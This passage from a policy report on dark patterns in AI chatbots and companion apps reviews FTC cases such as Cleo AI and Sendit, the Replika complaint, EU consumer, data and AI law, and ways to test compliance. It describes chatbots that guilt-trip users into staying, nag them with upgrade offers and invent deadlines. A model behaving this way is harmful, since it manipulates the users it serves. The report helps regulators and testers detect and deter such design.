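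| Group | Followed the steer |
| --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% |
| Explanation of dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Explanation and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference compared with no help, a fall of 18 percentage points. For the hotel, the share of people choosing the worse deal fell from 50% to 13%. Making people write a reply had no detectable added effect, but with 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of warning.

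The detector also gave too many warnings. It agreed with the script on 92% of turns when the researchers were selecting a detector, but on only about 80% during the experiment. People in the most successful group received about 13 warnings each, about four of them at points where the script had no dark pattern. Human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of such turns, so most of the four were probably false alarms. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general suspicion of the chatbot. Comparing people's choices after harmless suggestions would help separate the effect of suspicion from that of accurate warnings.

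The most important result for anyone who relies on complaints is that 80% of participants never flagged any of the ten dark patterns, even though they could flag a suspicious message at any time by clicking an icon beside it. The dismissible warnings changed what participants did but didn't make them flag more. If so few people report a dark pattern when it takes one click, far fewer will write to a regulator about it.

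## Bringing a case under existing law

An investigator who has recorded a dark pattern still has to show that the company broke a particular law, by restating the pattern in that law's terms and finding evidence for each thing the law requires. The two statutes that the FTC mainly uses against these designs don't mention dark patterns, and the European provision that describes them most directly excludes most consumer cases.

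### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and each word has its own test.

A practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
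- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A small loss can count as substantial when many people suffer it. The FTC used this test in 2022 against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, alleging that confusing buttons led players to buy items by accident. Epic agreed to pay $245 million.

Meta AI's promise to keep a secret fits the deception test better. The FTC would need a transcript of the promise, evidence that employees can read the chats, and a reason to think the promise leads people to share more. Meta could reply that no person wrote the promise. In a 2024 Canadian small-claims case, Air Canada similarly argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about refunds, and lost. That decision doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning is sensible, since the company chose to let the chatbot answer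 customers.

### Three duties for subscriptions

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010, covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. Most chatbot subscriptions work this way because they renew until the customer cancels. The seller must:

1. disclose all material terms clearly before taking billing details
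2. get the customer's express informed consent before charging
3. provide a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA doesn't define "simple", so the FTC has to persuade a court that a particular process is too hard. In the invented example of Pallo, the missing cancel button would be a better argument than the ten steps it took to cancel.

ROSCA also makes it easier to recover money. A 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the FTC from getting refunds by suing directly under the main provision it had used for Section 5 cases, and a first breach of Section 5 normally carries no fine. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can get both refunds and civil penalties, as it did in the Amazon Prime settlement.

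### The case against Cleo AI

Cleo AI offers small cash advances through a phone app and markets itself as an "AI financial assistant". In March 2025, the FTC sued it and announced a settlement at the same time. An unredacted version of the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) sets out the evidence in unusual detail.

The app offered two subscriptions, Plus at $5.99 a month and Builder at $14.99. Advertisements promised Plus customers up to $250 "today" or "instantly". Customers learned how much they could borrow only after subscribing and giving their billing details. Most Plus subscribers got less than $45, and fast delivery of the money cost another $3.99 to $9.99.

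The FTC alleged that, until at least late 2023, Cleo didn't let users with an unpaid advance cancel in the app. Customer service staff told those who tried to cancel that they had to repay the advance first, often adding that the "system" would not allow a cancellation, and the monthly fee continued in the meantime.

| Allegation | Main evidence in the complaint | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few people could get the advertised amounts | Adverts, app screens, customers' messages, and a figure of 0.3% for Plus customers with an advance who received $250 | Deception, and unclear terms under ROSCA |
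| Money "today" cost extra and could still arrive the next day | App screens, customers' messages and staff chats | Deception, and unclear terms under ROSCA |
| People with an unpaid advance couldn't cancel | Replies from customer service and one customer's message | No simple way to stop charges under ROSCA |

The evidence on cancelling takes up only four of the complaint's 63 numbered paragraphs. The FTC quoted 14 customers' messages about amounts, fees and speed, but only one about cancelling, from a person who had asked "over and over and over". It showed no screens from the cancellation process and did not say how many people were affected. The evidence was probably still enough, because the replies from customer service stated a fixed rule, and a clear statement of company policy can be stronger evidence than many complaints from people who couldn't work out why they were stuck.

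Cleo could end a customer's subscription and still collect the advance, so under the removal test for forced action, repayment wasn't necessary for cancelling. This would rebut any argument by Cleo that a customer who still owes money shouldn't be able to leave.

The FTC also left out possible deception claims. Its deception charge covers only the size and speed of the advances. Its picture of the Builder sign-up page shows the words "Cancel anytime", which, if the FTC's account is right, was untrue for people with an unpaid advance. Small print on another page told customers they could apply for an advance without subscribing, but the large button led to the Plus plan. A tester who finds a similar page in a chatbot app should save it, because a false promise about cancelling or a hidden free option could support a deception claim.

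Outsiders could have collected the adverts, the app screens and a record of their own attempt to cancel, but not the staff chats. In one chat, an employee asked whether Cleo could disclose the amounts "before taking money from people", then joked about hiding in a bunker. Such messages make it hard for a company to say that it didn't know, though they aren't needed to prove deception.

### The settlement and the refunds

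Cleo agreed to pay $17 million. The FTC said the order would bar the company from misleading people about its advances and would require clear subscription terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. The order would last ten years, according to the National Law Review. Cleo settled before trial, so no court ruled on whether blocking these cancellations broke the law.

The refunds took another year and a half. Newsroom America's *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026) reported the announcement on 8 October 2026. According to Money Talks News' *FTC to Send Out $15.8M for Cleo AI Refund* (2026), the FTC was due to start sending PayPal payments to 2,124,796 people on 27 October, and recipients had 30 days to accept them.

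That comes to about $7.44 each, a little more than one month of Plus. The money was for customers who had paid for eligible instant advances. Someone who paid for several unwanted months of a subscription but never bought an instant advance would apparently get nothing, so the refunds don't show how many people had trouble cancelling or how much it cost them.

### How far the chatbot was at issue

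The complaint against Cleo describes the product as a personal finance app and never mentions a chat assistant. None of the three charges depends on anything a chatbot said, and attempts to cancel failed because of an account rule that human staff enforced.

Two passages in the complaint are more relevant to AI. The FTC described an AI scoring system that decided whether to offer an advance and how much, but it objected to Cleo's failure to tell customers the amount before they paid. It also quoted a staff conversation from March 2021, in which an employee noticed that Cleo's "auto-replies" promised same-day payment for $3.99 and asked whether this was wrong, since payment could take 24 hours. The FTC didn't explain in the complaint whether those replies came from the chat assistant or an ordinary support tool.

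Cleo is a good precedent for cases about chatbot subscriptions that people can't cancel, because a regulator can use the same charges whether the subscription pays for a language model, a music service or a loan. It is a weak precedent for cases about manipulation in a chatbot's replies.

### Genesis Tech and Sendit

The same approach works against much larger operations. The FTC filed its complaint against Genesis Tech on 2 June 2026, and by 17 June a federal court had temporarily halted the business, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) reports. The defendants are 15 companies and eight individuals, whose products include fitness apps, PDF tools, and a horoscope service that sells chats with psychics. The FTC doesn't name an AI chatbot among the products.

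The FTC alleges that the companies hid recurring charges in small print, left cancel options out of their websites and apps, or made people explain why they wanted to leave. Some customers were allegedly charged again after a confirmed cancellation. The allegations are still unproven, but the halt shows that a court can act within weeks when the FTC presents evidence of widespread deception.

The case against Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, is a closer match for a sales pitch inside a conversation. The FTC alleged, again under the FTC Act and ROSCA, that Sendit sent users fake messages and sold a "Diamond Membership" by promising to reveal who had sent them. It also alleged that Sendit gave buyers false information about the fake senders and didn't clearly tell them that it would bill them as much as $9.99 every week. A companion app that invented a message or a secret to sell an upgrade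 could face a similar claim. A case against an app that merely asked too often would be harder to bring, because the Sendit case rests on false statements and undisclosed charges.

### The complaint against Replika

Individuals and campaign groups can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can ask the FTC to investigate. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode did so over Replika, a chatbot made by Luka.

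According to TJLP's (2025) summary, the groups allege that Luka's advertising for Replika promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who don't exist. They also argue that the app's human-like design deceives people into unhealthy attachments.

*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes two allegations about upgrades. One concerns the blurred "romantic" images that CDT lists as a bait and switch, and the other is that Replika suggests upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. Replika didn't respond to Chow's requests for comment.

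These allegations vary in strength. A fake testimonial is a false statement in a fixed advert, so an investigator can save it and check whether the person exists. The blurred image may be deceptive if users reasonably believe that the companion has sent them something they can open for free. A case based on the timing of an upgrade message is harder to make, because the FTC would have to show that the timing caused substantial injury, such as heavy spending by dependent users, and that users couldn't reasonably have avoided that injury.

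The FTC's leadership may also resist claims about emotion. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in January 2025, said in a 2024 statement on targeted advertising, quoted by Chow, that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". A complaint about false advertising or unwanted charges avoids that objection.

Nearly two years later, the FTC doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint. It usually keeps investigations private, so the silence doesn't prove that it rejected the allegations.

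In September 2025, the FTC began a wider inquiry into companion chatbots. Its *Order to File a Special Report* required seven companies, not including Luka, to answer questions about advertising, safety and data within 45 days. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* lists questions about subscription revenue, in-app purchases, and how often and how long people chat. The inquiry is a study, not a prosecution, but a case about upgrade pressure would need these kinds of records.

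A later filing fits ROSCA more closely. In March 2026, Truth in Advertising (2026) asked the FTC to investigate Shapes, an AI companion platform that advertises its models as free. According to the letter, more than half of the models require a virtual currency, and anyone who buys it is automatically enrolled in top-ups disclosed only in the fine print. If that is right, the strongest claims are that Shapes does not disclose its terms clearly or get informed consent. A tester could check both by making one purchase and recording the checkout. Shapes had not replied to Truth in Advertising by the time the group sent the letter.

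### European consumer law

The European Union regulates dark patterns through several overlapping laws rather than a single one. The most useful for chatbots is the oldest, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. National authorities enforce it against businesses that deal with consumers, including sellers of apps and subscriptions.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions, much as the FTC Act does. It also prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair a person's freedom of choice. Authorities can act without proving that the company intended harm or that anyone lost money, but they must show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they wouldn't otherwise take. The European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets such decisions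 broadly, and they can include deciding to keep using a service.

For hard-to-cancel flows, authorities must consider under the directive any onerous or disproportionate barrier that the trader puts in the way of ending a contract. An exit map is well suited to showing such barriers. Since June 2026, another EU directive has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function, but only for contracts that customers still have a right to withdraw from. That right normally lasts 14 days, so the function doesn't help someone who wants to leave after six months.

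The directive's list of practices that are always unfair may cover nagging. It includes persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, email or "other remote media". An authority could argue that this includes a chatbot's repeated sales pitches, especially if they arrive as notifications. The company could reply that, unlike someone who gets a cold call, the user opened the app and can close it. Nobody appears to have tested the authority's argument on a chatbot.

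Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, used these rules in 2025 to open a case against the chatbot company DeepSeek over whether it warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Consumer law can therefore apply to chatbots, although this case wasn't about nagging, cancelling or forced action.

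### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best fit for forced action that involves personal data. Where a company relies on consent, people must give it freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Authorities must give particular weight to whether the company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. This criterion is close to the removal test, and it makes compulsory consent to training suspect.

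A company can avoid the rules on consent by relying on another legal ground, such as its "legitimate interests". It must then show that using the data is necessary for those interests and that people's rights don't outweigh them. So an investigator should first find out which ground the company claims, usually from its privacy notice. Whatever the ground, the GDPR also bars companies from collecting more data than they need, which would cover a returns chatbot that insists on an unnecessary phone number.

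The clearest penalty against a companion app came under the GDPR, when Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 over Replika. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) links the fine to inadequate age checks. The authority also objected to Luka's legal grounds for using data and to its privacy notice. The decision didn't concern upgrade prompts or cancellation, so it is a precedent for applying the GDPR to a companion app but offers little guidance on dark patterns.

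### Article 25 and the AI Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems like the obvious law to use. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also allows the Commission to issue guidance on repeating a request after the user has already chosen, and on making a service harder to leave than to join.

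Most chatbot cases fall outside Article 25 for two reasons. First, it covers only online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that description. An app where people publish characters for others to use is more likely to count as a platform, but small companies are generally exempt. Second, Article 25 excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers, which includes most pressure to buy, renew or hand over data.

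In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for breaching Article 25, because the site's paid blue tick suggested that X had verified the account holder's identity. No decision appears to have applied Article 25 to a chatbot's replies.

The AI Act, by contrast, covers AI systems directly. Since February 2025 it has banned those that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

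- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A related ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. For most companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

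The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time, but the threshold is high. The farewell lines that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in a chat for another minute or so, which falls far short of that threshold. An authority would need to link such tactics to something much worse, such as lost savings or a serious decline in someone's health. Lawful advertising and ordinary persuasion don't breach the ban by themselves.

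No authority appears to have used the ban against a dark pattern in a chatbot. For most complaints about billing or upgrades, older consumer law is the better choice because it doesn't require significant harm. The Australian case over Copilot also relies on general consumer law. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address some of the remaining gaps.

### Choosing a claim

Nagging is the hardest of the three patterns to turn into a legal claim. The harm comes from repetition, and each request on its own may be truthful, polite and easy to refuse. American law has no general rule against asking too often. Under the unfairness test, a company can argue that the injury is trivial and that users can avoid it by closing the app.

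A false statement made during the nagging may be easier to prosecute. In the earlier invented conversation, the companion offered Premium at half price "until midnight" after the user refused to buy it. If the same discount is available the next morning, the deadline was false, and a screenshot from each day may be enough to prove it. The repeated offers then help show that the statement was part of a pattern.

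If the company made no false statement, investigators need evidence of harm. The company's logs could show how many people bought an upgrade only after refusing it several times, and how many of them soon cancelled or asked for a refund. High figures would be much stronger evidence than a transcript of an irritating chat, though they wouldn't prove that every buyer gave in to pressure.

| Pattern | Strongest claim | Proof needed | Weak point |
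| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagging | US: deception if the requests include a false statement, otherwise unfairness. EU: an aggressive practice under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Repeated test conversations with the refusals marked, plus proof of the false statement or of the harm | Annoyance is rarely a substantial injury, and the EU rule on persistent solicitations seems untested inside a chat |
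| Hard-to-cancel flow | US: no simple way to stop charges, under ROSCA. EU: a disproportionate barrier to ending a contract, under the same directive | An exit map, a recording of sign-up for comparison, and bills from after the attempt to cancel | Neither law sets a maximum number of steps, and an app store may control the billing |
| Forced action | US: deception if the company hides that a step is optional. EU: invalid consent or excessive data collection under the GDPR | A recording of the demand and of what happens after a refusal, plus evidence that the service works without the step | An openly stated demand may be lawful in the US, and in the EU the company may rely on a legal ground other than consent |

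## Writing a new rule and testing compliance

Existing consumer law covers false statements and unwanted charges fairly well, but it is harder to apply to repeated requests and pleas not to leave. Lawmakers who want to cover these practices have to decide what a new rule should ban or require, and how to check whether a chatbot complies.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What it catches in a chatbot | What it misses |
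| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ban on manipulation | Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act | New tricks, including ones that arise from training | Little in principle, but the authority has to argue each case |
| List of banned patterns | India's 2023 guidelines | Familiar patterns, such as repeated sales pitches | Tricks that nobody has listed yet |
| Required feature | Germany's cancel button | A missing way out of the account | Whatever the chatbot says to someone who is leaving |
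| Duty to test and report | Article 14 of the EU's proposed KIDS Act | Behaviour that appears in only some replies | Anything the company doesn't measure |

India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued its guidelines on dark patterns in November 2023. They ban 13 named patterns, including nagging, forced action and the "subscription trap", and apply to platforms that sell goods or services in India. A regulator enforcing a list like this only has to show that a design fits a definition.

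But definitions written for shopping can fit chatbots poorly. The Indian definition of nagging covers repeated requests intended to bring about a transaction and commercial gain. A companion chatbot that keeps pitching its Premium plan would meet that definition, but one that keeps begging a free user to stay might not. In June 2025 the authority told online shopping platforms to audit themselves for dark patterns within three months, which added some testing to the list.

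A duty to test suits a chatbot's replies better because they vary from one conversation to the next. The European Commission proposed such a duty in September 2026 in the KIDS Act, a bill on children's use of online services. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that it would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring. Providers would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

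Roeingh doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependency, since the harm may build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless. This is a serious problem for a duty to test, because measuring dependency would take a long study of real users, while a tester needs only an afternoon to count how often a chatbot pleads after a goodbye.

### Click-to-cancel in the United States

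The FTC adopted its click-to-cancel rule in October 2024. It would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, through the same medium. It would also have barred them from making customers talk to a chatbot to cancel unless those customers had used one to sign up. Pallo, the invented service whose website sent customers to its chatbot to cancel, would have broken the rule.

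The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The technology writer Bode blames politics and points to the Trump appointees on the court. The court gave a procedural reason. If a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the FTC must first publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect and did not publish the analysis after an administrative law judge disagreed.

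The ruling therefore doesn't prevent the FTC from adopting a similar rule through the proper procedure. In early 2026 the agency restarted the process with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comments that binds nobody. It doesn't appear to have adopted a replacement by early December 2026, so federal cases still depend on ROSCA's requirement of a "simple" way to stop charges, which the law doesn't define.

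New York City has meanwhile adopted its own click-to-cancel rule. Mayor Zohran Mamdani issued an executive order on subscriptions in January 2026, and his office announced the rule in July. As Bode describes it, consumers must be able to cancel as easily as they signed up. If read strictly, the rule could stop a company that offers one-click sign-up from asking people for a password before they cancel, or from warning them that they will lose their saved chats.

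Bode also warns that states and cities often announce consumer rules and then fail to enforce them, because taking on large companies is slow and expensive. Testers can check compliance by trying the same cancellation from inside and outside the city.

### Buttons in Europe

| Rule | In force | What the company must provide | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German cancel button | 1 July 2022 | A cancel button on the website, then a page to confirm | Covers contracts that people can make on a website |
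| French cancel function | 1 June 2023 | A free way to cancel online | Doesn't govern what a chatbot says along the way |
| EU withdrawal function | 19 June 2026 | A clearly labelled way to withdraw, a confirmation step and an acknowledgement | Lasts only as long as the right to withdraw, normally 14 days |
| UK subscription rules | Autumn 2026 at the earliest | Reminders, cooling-off periods and an online exit without unnecessary steps | Leaves room to argue about which steps are necessary |

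The German law's penalty is unusually practical because customers don't have to wait for an authority to act. If the company doesn't provide the button, customers can end the contract at any time without notice.

The UK rules come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The government planned to start them in spring 2026 but then postponed them, so anyone relying on them should check the current start date. The act's ban on unfair commercial practices has applied since April 2025.

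### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly, but mostly through warnings. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. The reminder must suggest a break and say that the chatbot isn't human. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar statement that the chatbot isn't human for users of any age. Mills notes that people can sue under the California law without waiting for a regulator.

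These reminders do little about pleas not to leave, which appear when someone has already decided to stop. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Washington State's HB 2225, which the legislature took up in 2026, comes closer to regulating pleas not to leave. It targets chatbots that simulate guilt, loneliness or distress when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account.

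### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on it.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but without the exclusions that keep most chatbot cases outside Article 25. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, though a company might still argue that a model's reply is not part of the interface.

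An annex would also ban certain practices in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists ten from a draft that leaked two days before publication. Five closely match cases from chatbots and apps.

| Practice in the leaked draft | Similar case |
| --- | --- |
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | Pallo's ten-step exit |
| Constantly pressing people to change a choice they have made | Premium offers that return after a refusal |
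| Wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative | Microsoft's alleged failure to mention plans without Copilot |
| Presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice | Modern Milkman's appeal about plastic waste |
| Notifications that falsely suggest someone has made contact | Sendit's alleged fake messages |

The other five are hidden prices or renewal terms, false claims about stock or popularity, repeated low-stock warnings at checkout, pre-selected extras and confusing double negatives. None clearly covers a returns chatbot that requires an unnecessary phone number, so data protection law would remain the better tool for that kind of forced action.

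Pleas not to leave could fall under the ban on constant pressure. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". An authority could therefore argue that a user who says goodbye has made such a decision and that repeated pleas are attempts to reverse it. A single "one more thing" would probably fall outside the list, although the general ban might cover it. The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law.

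Article 17, on addictive features, is the part most clearly aimed at chatbots. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that it covers "certain AI interactions" alongside features such as autoplay and engagement streaks. Bloomberg's account of the draft, summarised on a Serbian news site in *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026), describes these interactions as AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people chatting. The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

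For adults, Article 17 mostly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that this leaves the work to users. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

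It is unclear what the switch would turn off in a companion app. Stopping the app from pleading with users after they say goodbye would be useful, but removing all simulated affection would take away most of what users came for.

The proposal is more concrete about subscriptions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that every online subscription would need a termination button and that people could cancel in a few clicks. Free trials could become paid plans only if the customer actively accepted, and consumers would have a right to reach a human. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements.

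The law firm Goodwin (2025) suggested that the act could enter into force by late 2027. The rules would apply 12 months later, so late 2028 is a realistic date for them to start helping people, even if negotiations go smoothly.

### Whether existing law is enough

Before the Commission published its proposal, online platforms such as TikTok told it there was very little need for new rules, according to the European Parliament's short briefing *Digital Fairness Act*. Sceptics also fear that new rules would duplicate existing ones. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* observes that the EU's last round of consumer reforms is still settling in, and that cross-border investigations and class actions are increasing.

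Consumer bodies reply that the problems have persisted under those laws. The European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net), which helps people with cross-border disputes, still receives many complaints about subscription traps. In July 2026, it called for cancellation in no more than two or three clicks and a straightforward way to reach a person, so that chatbots don't become barriers (ECC-Net, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that regulators have to make complex assessments to prove a violation.

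The industry has a point about hard-to-cancel flows, since the FTC reached its settlement with Amazon without a click-to-cancel rule. But that took more than two years, and a three-click limit would have made clear from the start how many clicks were too many. The case for a new rule is strongest for pleas and repeated offers that contain no false statement.

The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. ECC-Net wants traders to prove that customers knowingly agreed to a subscription. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, Europe's main federation of consumer groups, calls for businesses to prove compliance once consumers report possible misconduct. Putting the burden on the company makes sense for chatbots because the company holds the logs and sign-up records. But the rule would need a threshold, or a few vague complaints could force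 a small company into an expensive defence.

### Turning CDT's recommendations into tests

In their CDT report, Joshi and colleagues recommend, among other things, simple ways to leave a conversation and an end to "emotionally manipulative" behaviour. These are sensible aims, but two testers could disagree about whether a product meets them. The table turns six of the recommendations into requirements a tester could check. Its numbers are only suggestions.

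| CDT's recommendation | Testable requirement | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple ways to leave | The reply to a clear goodbye contains no guilt, plea or teaser | Several hundred farewells in varied wording |
| Easy opt-outs | After the user turns off follow-up offers, none appears in the next ten replies or in a new chat | Repeated scripted chats |
| Natural breaks | A break reminder makes leaving as prominent as staying | Screenshots on each device |
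| Plan limits disclosed upfront | The company shows message limits before it asks for payment | A recorded purchase on each route |
| No use of attachment to drive purchases | The chatbot doesn't raise a paid plan in the five replies after the user expresses distress or affection | Scripted chats in the actual app |
| Clear labels on paid content | Each sponsored recommendation carries a label in the same message | Replies compared with the company's advertising records |

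The first requirement needs worked examples, such as "Goodbye and take care" for a pass and "Please don't leave, I need you!" for a fail. "You're leaving already?", the mild tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found most often, is harder to classify. The regulator has to decide how to treat it before testing starts, because that choice could determine whether an app passes.

A company can reasonably guarantee that every customer sees the right page about plan limits, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a guilt-inducing sentence. Rules about the model's replies therefore need a maximum failure rate and a test large enough to check it.

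### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a rule allows guilt-inducing replies to at most 1% of goodbyes, and a tester finds none in 300 conversations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

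If a chatbot gives no guilt-inducing replies in 300 test conversations, its true rate could still be up to about 1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 such replies in every 100,000 farewells. Dividing 3 by the number of clean conversations approximates this limit. The companion app Flourish had no manipulative replies in 200 farewells, so its true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

| Conversations with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100,000 farewells |
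| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

One failure in 300 conversations raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%, so the chatbot would no longer meet the 1% limit. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs to run 473 conversations.

A small test is also unfair to companies. A chatbot that fails in 0.5% of farewells is well within the limit but has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 conversations. With 3,000 conversations, the tester can allow up to 20 failures and still have less than a 5% chance of passing a chatbot whose true failure rate is 1% or more. The chatbot with the 0.5% rate would then pass about 92% of the time. Simulated users make tests of this size affordable.

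Grading adds its own errors. If the judge misses one failure in five, finding no failures in 300 conversations means the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2%, rather than 1%. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a chatbot with no failures will be recorded as having about six, so a person should read every flagged reply before anyone announces a result.

Which conversations a test samples can matter more than how many. Suppose 5% of a companion chatbot's chats last an hour and the rest are short, and it pleads after 10% of the long chats but never after the short ones. Its overall rate is 0.5%, which meets the limit, but its heaviest users get a plea after one in ten long chats. A test of only short chats would find no pleas. The rule should therefore set a separate limit for long conversations, with a separate sample to check it.

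A pass applies only to the version tested, so testers should run a smaller test after each major model update, using ordinary accounts and wording the company hasn't seen.

### Letting complaints trigger a test

Complaints can help a regulator decide which chatbots to test first. It could test a product whenever complaints about cancelling make up an unusually large share of its total and this is unlikely to be due to chance. In the earlier invented example, the product with 120 complaints would qualify, but not if it had drawn only 12.

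A single detailed complaint about a billing problem should be enough to prompt a test, since a few walkthroughs can confirm or refute it. A news story or an organised campaign might prompt an unnecessary test, but this does little harm as long as complaints lead only to a test, not a penalty.

Complaints miss patterns that people don't notice or report, so a regulator should also test a random selection of popular chatbots every year. If the random tests find as many failures as tests prompted by complaints, then complaints are a poor guide to where the problems are.

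### What strict rules could cost users

The easiest rule to test would ban a chatbot from asking any question after the user says goodbye. But that would also stop it from asking whether someone who has mentioned suicide is safe, or whether a user wants to save a document. The rule would need exceptions for both cases, and testers would have to check that companies don't apply them too broadly. For example, "Are you sure you're okay?" is a safety check after a conversation about self-harm, but after one about recipes it is an attempt to keep the user from leaving.

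Limits on memory involve a similar trade-off. The KIDS Act would by default bar chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh points out that memory can deepen attachment but can also help a chatbot respond to a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before. The exception would cover that child, but it would not let a chatbot that tutors maths remember the mistakes a child made last week.

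Too many controls can also defeat their purpose. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the planned off switches to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. One setting for all follow-up offers and emotional appeals would be better than a separate choice for each.

Companies may also respond to strict limits by making their chatbots colder with everyone, because a curt reply can't fail a test for guilt-tripping. A regulator could check for this by having the same graders mark whether each goodbye was polite and whether the chatbot had answered the user's last question.
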